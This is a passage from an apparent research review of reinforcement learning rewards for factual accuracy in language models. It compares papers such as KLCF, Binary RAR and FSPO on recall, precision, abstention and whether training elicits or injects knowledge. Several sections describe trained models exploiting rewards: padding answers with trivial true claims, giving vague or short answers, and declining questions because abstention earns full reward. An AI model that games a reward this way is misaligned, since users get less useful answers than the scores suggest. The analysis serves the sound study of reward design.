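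Suppose the checklist for Pierre Trudeau has 10 facts. A full biography makes 12 claims, gets 6 of the checklist facts right, contradicts 1 and omits 3, and its claims have an average truthfulness score of 0.80. A brief one makes 3 claims, gets 2 checklist facts right and omits 8, and its claims average 0.90. Which biography scores higher depends on the weights:

| | Recall | Precision | Truthfulness | Checklist only (⅓, ⅔, 0) | Truthfulness only (0, 0, 1) | Chosen mix (¼, ¼, ½) |
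|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full biography | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Brief biography | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Under the chosen mix, the full biography comes out only just ahead, and slightly different numbers would reverse the order. The mix also sets a lower threshold for checklist facts than for other claims. If the truthfulness model's score equals the model's chance of getting a fact right, adding one of the three missing facts to the full biography raises the reward when that chance exceeds about 61%. A claim that isn't on the checklist affects only the truthfulness average, so adding it raises the reward only if its score exceeds the current average of 80%. The reward therefore favours facts that the base model has already stated.

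### Saying less or saying more

Li and colleagues tried several sets of weights on the 14B model. One of their tests was LongWiki, which asks for long answers about topics from Wikipedia. Recall has a different meaning in this test. It is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 1, and it doesn't involve the checklist. A recall of 0.661 therefore corresponds to about 21 supported claims per answer. Dividing by precision gives a rough estimate of how many unsupported claims accompany them:

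| Weights (recall, precision, truthfulness) | Recall | Precision | Supported claims, roughly | Unsupported claims, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.661 | 0.435 | 21 | 27 |
| Checklist only (⅓, ⅔, 0) | 0.678 | 0.424 | 22 | 29 |
| Equal weights (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.695 | 0.490 | 22 | 23 |
| Chosen mix (¼, ¼, ½) | 0.681 | 0.552 | 22 | 18 |
| No recall reward (0, ⅓, ⅔) | 0.434 | 0.679 | 14 | 7 |
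| Truthfulness only (0, 0, 1) | 0.369 | 0.724 | 12 | 5 |

(The last two columns are approximate because the published figures are averages over answers and the cap hides any supported claims beyond 32.)

The truthfulness reward alone produces the highest precision, largely because the model leaves out more claims. It drops about 22 unsupported claims, but also 9 supported ones. With the chosen mix of rewards, it drops about 10 unsupported claims and keeps all the supported ones. The mix makes the model more selective, but recall rises by only 0.02, so the model isn't making fuller use of its knowledge on this test.

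Other tests show more growth. On LongFact, which asks about particular people and objects, the same training raised recall from 0.614 to 0.776, or from about 39 supported claims to 50. Precision rose only from 0.685 to 0.704, so the number of unsupported claims probably rose slightly too. On LongWiki, the 32B model's recall rose from 0.664 to 0.812 and its precision from 0.453 to 0.532. The instruction-tuned 14B model's recall rose from 0.548 to 0.708 and its precision from 0.548 to 0.580.

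Longer answers account for some of this. In the 14B training run, responses grew from about 100 tokens to about 700. Li and colleagues also trained a different starting model with a simpler reward that combined the share of supported claims with the number of claims. This raised LongWiki recall from 0.503 to 0.616, compared with 0.663 for KLCF, so most of the gain in recall didn't require a checklist.

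Rewards for precision alone do not always lower recall, although Li and colleagues write that those based on FActScore, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, consistently do. Training the 14B base model with such a reward lowered its recall on LongWiki from 0.661 to 0.532 but raised it slightly on LongFact and on Factory, a harder set of questions. Training it for truthfulness alone also raised recall slightly on those two tests. But GPT-4.1, used as the judge, picked the truthfulness-trained model's answers over the base model's only 37% of the time on LongFact and 15% on Factory. That model may have kept up its number of correct claims by making safer, less useful ones.

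### Does the trained model stay within what it knew?

KLCF's stated objective forbids statements outside the base model's knowledge, but the training doesn't enforce this. The truthfulness model learns to separate claims that Wikipedia supports from claims that it refutes, rather than known facts from unknown ones. A true claim that the base model would never have made can therefore still get a high score if it looks plausible. The training data for the truthfulness model also left out every claim for which the verifier found too little information. On a balanced test, the truthfulness model judged about 83% of claims correctly.

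The checklist records only part of what the base model knows. A fact with a 5% chance of appearing in any one answer will be absent from all eight about 66% of the time. The trained model may state such a fact later, and the reward will treat it the same as a fact the base model didn't know.

Li and colleagues turned off the KL penalty, but the measured divergence from the base model rose only to about 0.005. Such a small change is consistent with the elicitation account but doesn't prove it, because a new date or name takes up only a few tokens in an answer of several hundred.

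Before training, the instruction-tuned model wrote that the lawyer Amal Clooney was born on 18 April 1978 and studied at St Edmund Hall, Oxford, and Columbia Law School. After training, it gave the correct birthday, 3 February 1978, and the correct institutions, St Hugh's College and New York University. Three lucky guesses in one answer are unlikely, so the model had probably stored these facts. But it is hard to tell what training changed, because the paper prints only one answer from each version. Before training, the model might have given the right birthday in half its samples or in none.

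Li and colleagues describe the exclusion of new knowledge as a deliberate design choice, but they do not test for it directly. Their results show that a reward made from the model's earlier output is enough to produce large gains, but not that the trained model contains no new facts. A direct test would check whether the supported claims in the trained model's answers also appear in several hundred answers from the base model.

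### A score of zero for any contradiction

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler reward, which they call binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). The reward is 1 if a verifier finds no conflict between the answer and a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise. They trained two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on questions people had asked chatbots. They collected up to ten web pages for each question in advance, and the verifier checked each answer against the eight passages most relevant to it.

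The paper at one point describes an answer as correct if evidence supports all the information in it, but the verifier is instructed to award 1 even if the answer contains information missing from the documents, as long as nothing in the answer contradicts them. An invented detail that no web page mentions therefore doesn't lower the model's reward.

The long-answer tests are stricter because every unsupported claim counts as a hallucination. By that measure, the 8B model's average hallucination rate fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, a relative reduction that the paper reports as 39.3%. Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so biographies had about 16 fewer unsupported claims on average.

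A reward aimed at contradictions also removes claims that are merely unsupported, probably because the model can't predict which of its doubtful claims the documents will contradict. Dropping any doubtful claim therefore raises its expected reward. If each claim has a 5% chance of being contradicted, an answer with 30 claims gets the reward 21% of the time, and one with 14 claims gets it 49% of the time.

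An all-or-nothing score also removes one incentive to pad. If a model gets credit for the share of its claims that are true, an answer with 8 true claims and 2 false ones scores 0.8, and adding 10 trivial truths raises the score to 0.9. Both versions score 0 under Binary RAR because they contain false claims. In the same experiments, a reward based on the share of supported claims reduced long-answer hallucinations to 40.6%, almost as low as with Binary RAR. However, it lowered the 8B model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2, while Binary RAR lowered it only to 53.9.

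This comparison may make Binary RAR look somewhat better than it is. The researchers planned to stop training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, and they later used the same benchmarks as evidence that training had preserved general ability. The rule evidently didn't prevent a 23% fall in AlpacaEval score for the model trained with the graded reward.

A binary score doesn't prevent a model from saying too little, since an empty answer contradicts nothing. When Chen, Asai and colleagues compared KL penalties, a weight of 0.001 led to short, uninformative answers, and a weight of 0.003 prevented this. At the theoretical optimum, the two weights would have nearly the same effect, because both allow the probability of a rewarded answer to grow by an enormous factor. The larger penalty must therefore have worked by slowing the model's change during a limited training run.

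### Fewer wrong short answers, the same forced accuracy

The researchers also gave the 8B model short questions from PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects, and from the GPQA science test. They asked each question once with permission to say "I don't know" and once with an instruction to give a best guess. (The correct and declined shares below follow from the published error rates, abstention rates and accuracy on attempted questions.)

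| Test | Wrong (%) | Correct (%) | Declined (%) | Correct when forced to answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 71.2 → 26.8 | 20.4 → 18.0 | 8.4 → 55.2 | 20.2 → 20.6 |
| GPQA | 50.0 → 28.3 | 48.8 → 44.2 | 1.2 → 27.5 | 48.2 → 48.8 |

The abstract describes these results as 44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers, but those figures are percentage points. The relative reductions are 62% and 43%. The model also abstained selectively. After training, it answered 18% of all PopQA questions correctly, whereas before training it would have got only about 10% right if it had declined the same number at random.

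The last column shows the model's accuracy when it had to answer, which few studies report. This accuracy was almost the same as before training. The PopQA percentages are consistent with a sample of 500 questions, which would make the gain there two questions. Training therefore removed most of the wrong answers with almost no net change in how many correct answers the model could give. This is strong evidence that the model had learned when to decline. It is also evidence against a large improvement in recall on these questions, although the model could have gained some facts and lost others.

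Binary RAR gives an abstention a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer, so answering never has a higher expected reward than abstaining and matches it only when the model is certain. The model still attempted 45% of PopQA questions, so the reward alone doesn't explain its behaviour. The KL penalty and early stopping probably preserved many of its original answers.

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Peking University and Xiaomi used a reward that favours correct answers over refusals. For short questions, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so answering had a higher expected reward than refusing if the chance of being right exceeded 10%. Before training, their MiMo-7B model was right on 37% of the TriviaQA questions it attempted and fewer than 4% of the SimpleQA questions it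 attempted. The reward therefore favoured answering on TriviaQA and refusing on SimpleQA, which is roughly what the model learned to do. With a reward for the final answer only, its wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 51.1% to 12.4% while correct ones stayed at 1.9%. On TriviaQA, correct answers rose from 36.5% to 43.3%.

On TriviaQA, wrong answers fell sharply during the first 40 training steps, while accuracy hardly moved. Accuracy rose only after the error rate had levelled off. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to stop giving incorrect information before it learns to produce correct answers. The later rise could reflect better recall, but it could also reflect practice in giving answers in the expected form, because the training data included TriviaQA questions and the reward required an exact match.

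Learned caution can also depend on the prompt. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the test prompts lacked this instruction, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

### Padding and brevity

A model can make more correct statements without recalling anything more useful. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) at Meta encountered this problem in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one of their early models said that he was an immigration attorney and that few details were available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on both accuracy and detail, although it never mentioned that Wildes defended John Lennon against deportation, the case he is best known for.

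Their reward for a correctly formatted answer has three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{a judge prefers the answer to a reference}],$$

where $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ the number that web searches support. The reference answer comes from a model without the new training. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own most accurate answers, then applied GRPO with different weights. The averages over six tests of long answers were:

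| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Answers preferred to the original model's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
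| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision alone didn't make the model say less, possibly because of the 1 in the reward's denominator. One correct claim scores only 0.5, while ten score 0.91 and fifty score 0.98, so very short answers score lower even when every claim is correct. With the detail reward added, the model made 63% more supported claims than the original model, but GPT-4o, the judge in the final evaluation, preferred its answers only 37% of the time. The researchers found that many of the extra claims were true but general statements with little bearing on the question.

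This makes supported claims weaker evidence that a model has gained knowledge. A model would make more correct statements if training had injected new knowledge, but also if it had only learned to add true statements that the original model could have made. The same caution applies to KLCF's recall on LongWiki and LongFact, because that measure counts any supported claim up to a fixed number.

The version with precision and relevance rewards is better evidence, because its answers contained 5.5 more supported claims and 11.3 fewer unsupported ones without a fall in preference. Its reinforcement learning used only about 4,000 questions, which probably did not cover most of the subjects in the tests, so the gain is unlikely to come from new facts learned in training. However, automated judges produced all these results, and the researchers report no human validation.

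Wang and colleagues found the opposite failure, brevity. In their reward for long answers, an answer earned 1 only if reference documents supported every claim, with small deductions for poor formatting and low information content. Multiplying the average number of claims by their accuracy gives the following estimates for LongFact:

| Model and training | True claims per answer | Other claims per answer |
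|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, before | 19.7 | 3.6 |
| MiMo-7B, reward for the final answer only | 14.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 20.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, reward for the final answer only | 10.8 | 0.4 |

Qwen3-4B lost more than nine true claims in removing about two that were false or unsupported. Its claim precision rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, but precision does not measure how much information was lost.

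The paper's measure of whole-answer accuracy favours refusals even more, because it counts an answer with no claims as correct. On FActScore questions, which ask for biographies, training raised Qwen3-4B's score from 5% to 44%. A manual check found that the trained model refused about 30% of the questions. If all these refusals counted as correct, only about 14% of the questions received a biography without errors.

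Wang and colleagues tried two ways to restore detail. First, they rewarded the model for making as many claims as it did before training. This lengthened the answers but produced the lowest accuracy of the alternatives they compared. They also tried rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but this had little effect on the number of claims, perhaps because the judge preferred short, accurate answers to long ones full of errors.

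They also compared an all-or-nothing reward with one based on the share of supported claims. The share-based reward slightly improved the accuracy of individual claims but made little difference at the level of whole answers. This is consistent with the results for Binary RAR, whose main advantage was in general helpfulness, and suggests that the choice of reward matters less for accuracy.

### Rewards for individual steps of reasoning

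All the long-answer rewards discussed so far can leave the model's reasoning ungraded, so training may reinforce a false statement in the reasoning when the final answer is right. Li and Ng tried to prevent this with Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO). Each sentence of the reasoning scores +1 if their verifier labels it supported, 0 if neutral and −1 if contradicted. The total reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. A correct answer whose reasoning has two supported sentences, one neutral and one contradicted would earn $1 + (2-1)/4 = 1.25$.

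FSPO then adjusts the GRPO advantage sentence by sentence. It reverses the sign for a contradicted sentence in a better-than-average rollout and for a supported sentence in a worse-than-average one:

| Sentence | Advantage if the rollout has +1 | Advantage if the rollout has −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | +1 | +1 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Contradicted | −1 | −1 |

A neutral sentence in a good rollout therefore gains as much probability as a supported one. This makes sense for phrases such as "let me check", which state no fact. But it also reinforces invented claims that the evidence doesn't cover, so at this level FSPO discourages contradictions but not unsupported claims.

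Li and Ng used FSPO to train on 2,000 questions that require combining several facts and 8,000 math problems. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B improved from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA. FSPO also beat plain GRPO on the same training data. Their responses were similar in length, so the improvement didn't come from shorter reasoning.

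In HaluEval-QA, the model only has to choose the correct one of two candidate answers, so the base model began at about chance. Some larger reasoning models scored below 30%, which suggests that failures to follow the instructions lowered some scores. The trained model became better at recognizing correct answers, but not necessarily at recalling them, and none of the tests measured the accuracy of claims in long answers. The gains on HaluEval-QA stopped growing beyond 2,000 factual training questions, which is easier to explain if training mainly changed how the model used its knowledge than if it added facts.

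Wang and colleagues found much less benefit from supervising the reasoning. They compared three rewards for long answers, which checked either every claim in the reasoning, only the final answer, or a summary that the model wrote of its own reasoning. Checking all the reasoning helped when the model had a reference document, but lowered accuracy on LongFact. The researchers suggest that the grader treated tentative ideas as false claims, even though the model later corrected them.

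Checking a summary gave mixed results. On LongFact, Qwen3-4B's claim precision was 97.3% with the summary and 96.2% without it. On the biographies, Qwen3-4B's precision was 75.7% with the summary and 52.2% without it, while MiMo-7B's was 27.2% with it and 32.7% without it. Each of these tests had only 100 questions. In KnowRL, checking the facts in the reasoning added little to a reward for correct answers and refusals.

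The studies differ in too many ways to show whether sentence-level rewards work in general. FSPO's neutral label may protect tentative steps from unfair penalties, and its questions came with evidence that covered the reasoning well. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to be necessary for accuracy. Accuracy improved both in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' experiments, where the reasoning grew longer early in training, and in KLCF, where it became shorter when training started from the base model.

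### Refuted or merely unsupported

The elicitation account predicts that a model will make fewer claims that conflict with the evidence. Testing this in long answers requires separate counts of refuted and unsupported claims before and after training. None of these five papers reports such counts. Several of them penalise one kind of error during training and measure a broader one afterwards:

| Method | What the reward penalises | What the long-answer tests count as errors |
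|---|---|---|
| KLCF | Contradicted or missing checklist facts, and claims that seem false | All claims without support |
| Binary RAR | Any contradiction | All claims without support |
| *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | Claims without support | All claims without support |
| FSPO | Wrong final answers and contradicted sentences | No long-answer test |
| Wang and colleagues | Any claim without support | All claims without support |

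The distinction matters because few claims are refuted. Before training, Li and colleagues' verifier checked nearly 700,000 claims from the 14B model. It supported about 80%, refuted 4% and had too little information to judge 17%. Even on the questions most like those in LongWiki, it refuted only 9% of claims and had too little information to judge 32%.

Suppose an answer makes 100 claims, of which 80 are supported, 4 are refuted and 16 have no evidence either way. If training removes only 12 of the claims without evidence, the usual hallucination rate, which is the share of claims without support, falls from 20% to 9%. The answer still contains all 4 refuted claims, so this rate can fall sharply without any change in their number.

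KLCF's training curves provide some indirect evidence that contradictions do fall. On the training questions, the checklist recall reward rose from about 0.40 to 0.75 and the precision reward from 0.88 to 0.98. With 11 facts on an average checklist, this means roughly:

| Checklist facts per answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| Contradicted | 0.6 | 0.2 |
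| Missing | 6.0 | 2.6 |

The model stated nearly twice as many of these facts and contradicted about a third as many. Elicitation predicts this pattern, since the base model had produced every fact on the checklist at least once. But the questions came from the training set, and the same model supplied the reward and did the grading. That model got about 90% of the questions right on a small English test. The figures also exclude contradictions about anything outside the checklist.

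Short answers provide more direct evidence. An answer that names the wrong author or birthplace usually conflicts with a known fact, so it counts as a contradictory hallucination rather than just an unsupported claim. The fall in wrong answers on PopQA from 71.2% to 26.8% is therefore mostly a fall in contradictions, and forced accuracy shows that it happened without the model becoming able to answer more questions. A similar fall is plausible for long answers, but these experiments don't measure its size.

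## Sampling tests: does training reach facts the model could not produce before?

Binary RAR rewards an abstention as much as a correct answer. After training with it, the model declined far more questions, but when it had to answer, it got almost exactly as many right as before. When only correct answers are rewarded, a model can raise its reward only by giving more of them, and experiments with such rewards find large gains. The additional correct answers could be facts the model already held or facts it learned in training. Researchers try to distinguish the two by sampling the model before and after training.

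### A reward for correct answers only

In the most thorough of these experiments, Yang and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer factual questions with a single entity, such as a name or a date. The models had no documents, and the prompt asked for a concise answer with no reasoning first. A larger Qwen model judged each answer, which earned a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The researchers removed test questions about facts that appeared in training.

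For comparison, they trained the same models in other ways. Supervised fine-tuning used the reference answers. In rejection fine-tuning, the model answered each question five times, trained on one of its correct answers if it had given any, and repeated this for up to 15 rounds. These are the percentages of test questions that each model answered correctly with greedy decoding:

| Test and model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Rejection fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
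|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama | 63.54 | 62.35 | 65.21 | 69.89 |
| TriviaQA, OLMo | 54.86 | 57.67 | 59.63 | 65.85 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | 49.39 | 51.79 | 53.65 | 59.94 |
| Natural Questions, Llama | 30.15 | 29.45 | 36.70 | 46.39 |
| Natural Questions, OLMo | 22.79 | 25.39 | 25.33 | 36.91 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen | 21.42 | 23.67 | 27.03 | 34.12 |
| PopQA, Llama | 23.52 | 29.52 | 27.75 | 31.44 |
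| PopQA, OLMo | 21.07 | 25.74 | 25.93 | 27.48 |
| PopQA, Qwen | 16.96 | 22.07 | 21.16 | 22.27 |
| SimpleQA, Llama | 5.43 | 5.43 | 5.52 | 4.74 |
| SimpleQA, OLMo | 3.56 | 3.88 | 3.65 | 4.33 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen | 4.15 | 3.97 | 4.01 | 3.88 |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average across TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, and by 13 to 16 points on Natural Questions. SimpleQA showed no clear gain. Out of 2,192 questions, Llama got about 15 fewer right, OLMo 17 more and Qwen 6 fewer. (The paper's headline figure, an average relative gain of about 27%, includes SimpleQA. Without it, the average is 36%.)

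Larger models gained about as much. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. Its score before training was about the same as the 7B model's score after training, so on this test, training the 7B model raised accuracy about as much as switching to a model roughly ten times its size.

Yang and colleagues took the most common of 8 to 64 answers sampled from the original model and found only marginal gains. This should have worked as well as training if training only made the model commit to its most common answer. Training must therefore have moved some correct answers ahead of wrong ones that had been more common, on questions the model had not seen in training.

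### Which errors training corrected

To find out where the new correct answers came from, Yang and colleagues took the Natural Questions test items that each model got wrong before training. They sampled 128 answers to each item from that earlier model, counted the correct ones, and checked whether the trained model's greedy answer was right. When none of the 128 answers was correct, training fixed 6% to 13% of the errors, depending on the model. It fixed about 52% when 9 to 16 answers were correct, and about 84% when at least 65 were.

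This resembles the better-recall row of the invented test, where accuracy rose steeply on weakly recalled facts and only slightly on those never recalled. The never-sampled questions also contributed little to the total gain of 13 to 16 points. They made up about 18% of the training data, and if their share of the test was similar, correcting 6% to 13% of them would add only 1.1 to 2.3 points of accuracy. Even at a share of 30%, they would add at most 3.9 points.

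These rates leave out questions answered correctly before training but not after. Llama's net gain was about 536 correct answers out of 3,300 questions, so it must have corrected at least that many errors.

Yang and colleagues also compared the trained and original models' pass@k for up to 256 samples. With one or two samples, the trained models found a correct answer about as often as the original models did with 16 or 32. The gap between the trained and original models narrowed substantially by 256 samples. The researchers conclude that, given enough attempts, the original models could usually produce the facts that training made easier to produce.

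The narrowing gap is weaker evidence than the correction rates, because pass@256 also counts lucky guesses. On questions with few plausible answers, such as birth months, the two curves would meet even if training had taught the model every answer. A narrowing gap is much stronger evidence when the answers are hard to guess.

### The most useful training questions

Another experiment looked at which training questions produced the gain. Yang and colleagues sorted the questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions by how many of 128 samples were correct before training. They trained separate models on equally large groups and compared their test gains with the gain from the full training set. A further run combined never-sampled and partly accessible questions:

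| Training questions | Correct samples out of 128 | Share of the full gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Never sampled | 0 | 83% |
| Partly accessible | 3–64 | 70% |
| Highly accessible | 65 or more | 31% |
| Never sampled and partly accessible | 0 or 3–64 | 100% |

A model trained only on never-sampled questions improved on the ordinary test about 83% as much as a model trained on everything. According to the abstract, never-sampled questions drove about 83% of the gain, but the figures in the first three rows can't be shares of one total because they add up to 184%. The 83% also doesn't mean that most of the newly correct test answers had never appeared in samples.

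Training on hard questions is so effective partly because GRPO reinforces rare correct answers most strongly. A group of five answers that are all correct provides no learning signal, and such groups are common when the model already recalls the fact.

If the model never sampled a correct answer to a question before training, it can learn from that question only if a correct answer turns up during training. This can become more likely during the run, as successes on other questions improve recall in general. Yang and colleagues found that the average reward on these questions started near zero and climbed steadily.

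Learned guesses could produce the same climb, but memorising a guess about one fact doesn't help a model answer questions about unrelated ones. The 83% is therefore evidence that training on hard questions changes something general, which could be either better recall or answers better fitted to what the judge accepts.

### Does this rule out new knowledge?

Yang and colleagues conclude that training redistributes probability over existing knowledge and does not inject new facts. Their results support the first claim much better than the second. The tests exclude the trained facts, which makes the gains more convincing as evidence of recall, but those are also the facts that training would most plausibly have injected.

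Reward rose on training questions whose correct answers had not appeared in 128 samples, which could reflect injection of new facts. The models learned to answer some of these questions, either because they already stored the facts but rarely produced them, or because the reward reinforced lucky guesses. Adding questions about invented people to the training set would help separate the two explanations, because any gain on those questions would have to come from guessing.

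The filter for trained facts may also leave some closely related questions in the held-out test set. Its instructions include an example of a pair to keep, with a training question about which author created Hermione Granger and a test question about who wrote the Harry Potter series. Learning the first answer in training would make the second question much easier to answer. Pairs this close are probably uncommon.

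Part of the gain could also come from learning which form of answer the judge accepts. If the judge accepts only a full date and the model always gives just the year, none of 128 samples will count as correct, even if the model has learned the full date. If training then teaches the model to give full dates, it will seem to have gained a fact it could not produce before. In the hand-checked sample, the judge also recognised a larger share of the correct answers after training, so clearer phrasing may have contributed to the gain.

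On Natural Questions, the form of the answers probably explains only a minority of the gain. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on the form of the reference answers, yet it changed accuracy by only −0.7 to +2.6 points. Reinforcement learning with a reward for exact matches should teach that form more directly, but added only 1.4 to 3.7 points. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains on answers the judge has accepted, recovered at most 44% of the gain. None of these is a perfect control. Supervised fine-tuning can damage recall while it teaches form, and exact matching makes rewards scarce.

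On PopQA, however, supervised fine-tuning recovered 73% to 96% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Qwen scored 22.07% with supervised fine-tuning and 22.27% with reinforcement learning, a difference of about 17 questions out of 8,689. So for Qwen on PopQA, reinforcement learning on the model's own sampled answers was barely better than training on the reference answers.

PopQA's design may explain this. Its questions follow a few templates, such as asking for a person's occupation or a film's genre, and the filter keeps test questions that share an answer with training questions. Suppose 40% of the people in the occupation questions are politicians. A model that learns to answer "politician" whenever it doesn't recognise a name will be right about 40% of the time on those names. It has learned that the answer is common in the question set, without storing or recalling anything about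 the people. Sampling before training wouldn't reveal this, because "politician" would probably appear among the 128 answers.

Gains of 10 points are surprising and also call for caution because, in *Inside-Out*, using a classifier to choose among 1,000 samples beat greedy decoding by only 2.5 points. Reinforcement learning may use the model's stored knowledge better than a simple classifier can. But *Inside-Out* used only clearly defined questions with answers that are hard to guess, so learning the expected form or the most common answers would have helped less. Running Yang and colleagues' training on those questions would show how much of their gain remains.

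Training corrected some test questions whose correct answers had never appeared in samples from the original model, and it is unclear why. The model could probably already produce many of these answers, but only rarely. Other corrections may reflect a change in the form of the answer or a new default guess. Knowing how many of the same questions supervised fine-tuning corrected would help explain them. Because the tests excluded the trained facts, these corrections are poor evidence that training injected new knowledge. Overall, the results favour the elicitation account for untrained facts and leave open what happened to the trained ones.

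### Training a model to reason towards a fact

Yang and colleagues had their models answer directly, but in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt used TriviaQA to train OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it answers. An exact match with a reference answer earned 1, and an answer that merely contained the reference earned 0.5. A badly formatted answer lost 0.1. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

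They scored the results in two ways. One required an exact match. For the looser measure, another model extracted a single answer from the output, which counted as correct if it contained a reference answer:

| Test | Exact match (%) | Looser measure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5 → 63.6 | 60.1 → 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 6.0 → 18.2 | 30.7 → 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 7.5 → 17.0 | 25.5 → 27.6 |
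| SimpleQA | 1.8 → 3.3 | 3.5 → 4.1 |

On TriviaQA, exact-match accuracy rose by 27.1 points but the looser score rose by only 9.9, so about 17 points came from stating answers in the expected form. Wording may also explain part of the 9.9-point gain, since rewarding exact matches makes the reference wording more likely. On SimpleQA, the gain on the looser score was not statistically significant, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' result on that test.

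The gains on the looser measure are unlikely to come from lucky guesses that training reinforced. Training covered about 40,000 questions from a set of more than 64,000, so the model probably saw each question at most once, with eight attempts, and a lucky guess had only one chance to influence the weights. However, the paper doesn't mention removing facts from the tests that also appear in the training set, so the gains on Natural Questions and HotpotQA are safer evidence of better access than the larger gain on TriviaQA.

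Training on the model's own successful reasoning, without reinforcement learning, raised the looser TriviaQA score only to 63.8%. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers, with a stock phrase in place of reasoning, lowered recall to about 26%. The original model scored 45.2% even with its reasoning switched off, so the missing reasoning can't explain the whole drop.

It is less clear that the model learned to reason better. Its average reasoning length on TriviaQA grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and Ma and Hewitt report that the trained model often reached the correct answer earlier instead of working through more steps. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and settled on "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model answered Rudyard Kipling at once. This looks much like the change in Yang and colleagues' models, where a better answer came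 first. Accuracy on competition mathematics problems also rose, from 80.9% to 83.9%. Trivia facts can't explain that gain, so some of the improvement was probably more general than recall.

### Better recall without any training

Reasoning can help a model recall facts without any change to its weights. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. They used 1,000 questions from a checked version of SimpleQA and another 1,000 of the four hard-to-guess types used in *Inside-Out*. For each question, they sampled 100 answers with reasoning on and 100 with it off.

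Pass@k was higher with reasoning on for every model and on both question sets. The gap often widened as the number of samples grew, and reasoning sometimes nearly doubled Qwen's score on SimpleQA. About 90% of SimpleQA questions require only one step, and the multi-step questions didn't benefit more, so breaking complex questions into parts can't explain most of the gain.

This matters for the never-sampled questions in Yang and colleagues' study, because all 128 of their samples were direct answers. The model might have produced a missing fact if it had reasoned first, so direct answers alone can't show that training injected new knowledge.

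The largest gap may be partly due to the sampling settings, however. Qwen sampled only from the most probable tokens, which together made up 80% of the probability with reasoning off and 95% with reasoning on. The stricter cut-off, rather than the lack of reasoning, may therefore have excluded some answers. Gemini-2.5-Flash used the same settings in both modes and still improved with reasoning on, so the difference in cut-offs can't explain the whole effect.

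Gekhman and colleagues then tested why reasoning helps, using Gemini-2.5-Flash. First they replaced its reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy with one answer still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other questions. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so the model seems to benefit from the extra computation of more tokens, regardless of their content. On SimpleQA the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and filler never matched real reasoning across the full range of sample sizes.

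The content of the reasoning also matters. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning turned off. These facts helped more than filler text of similar length. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered "Jitari Malla", but with a list of the first nine kings it correctly named Birendra. The list also narrows the choice, so the improvement in this example isn't purely due to better recall. The facts still helped more than filler when a stricter filter removed every mention of the answer.

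Answers were more often wrong when the reasoning contained false facts. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of answers were correct when every stated fact was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the other questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions could cause both kinds of error, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared answers to the same question. They plotted accuracy with false facts against accuracy without them and fitted a line. Its slope was about 0.85, compared with the slope of 1 expected if false facts made no difference.

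That slope is weaker evidence than it looks, because random error in the horizontal measurement flattens a fitted line. With ten answers in each group and true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the expected slope would be about 0.83 even if false facts made no difference. Ten was the minimum group size, so noise probably explains only part of the gap.

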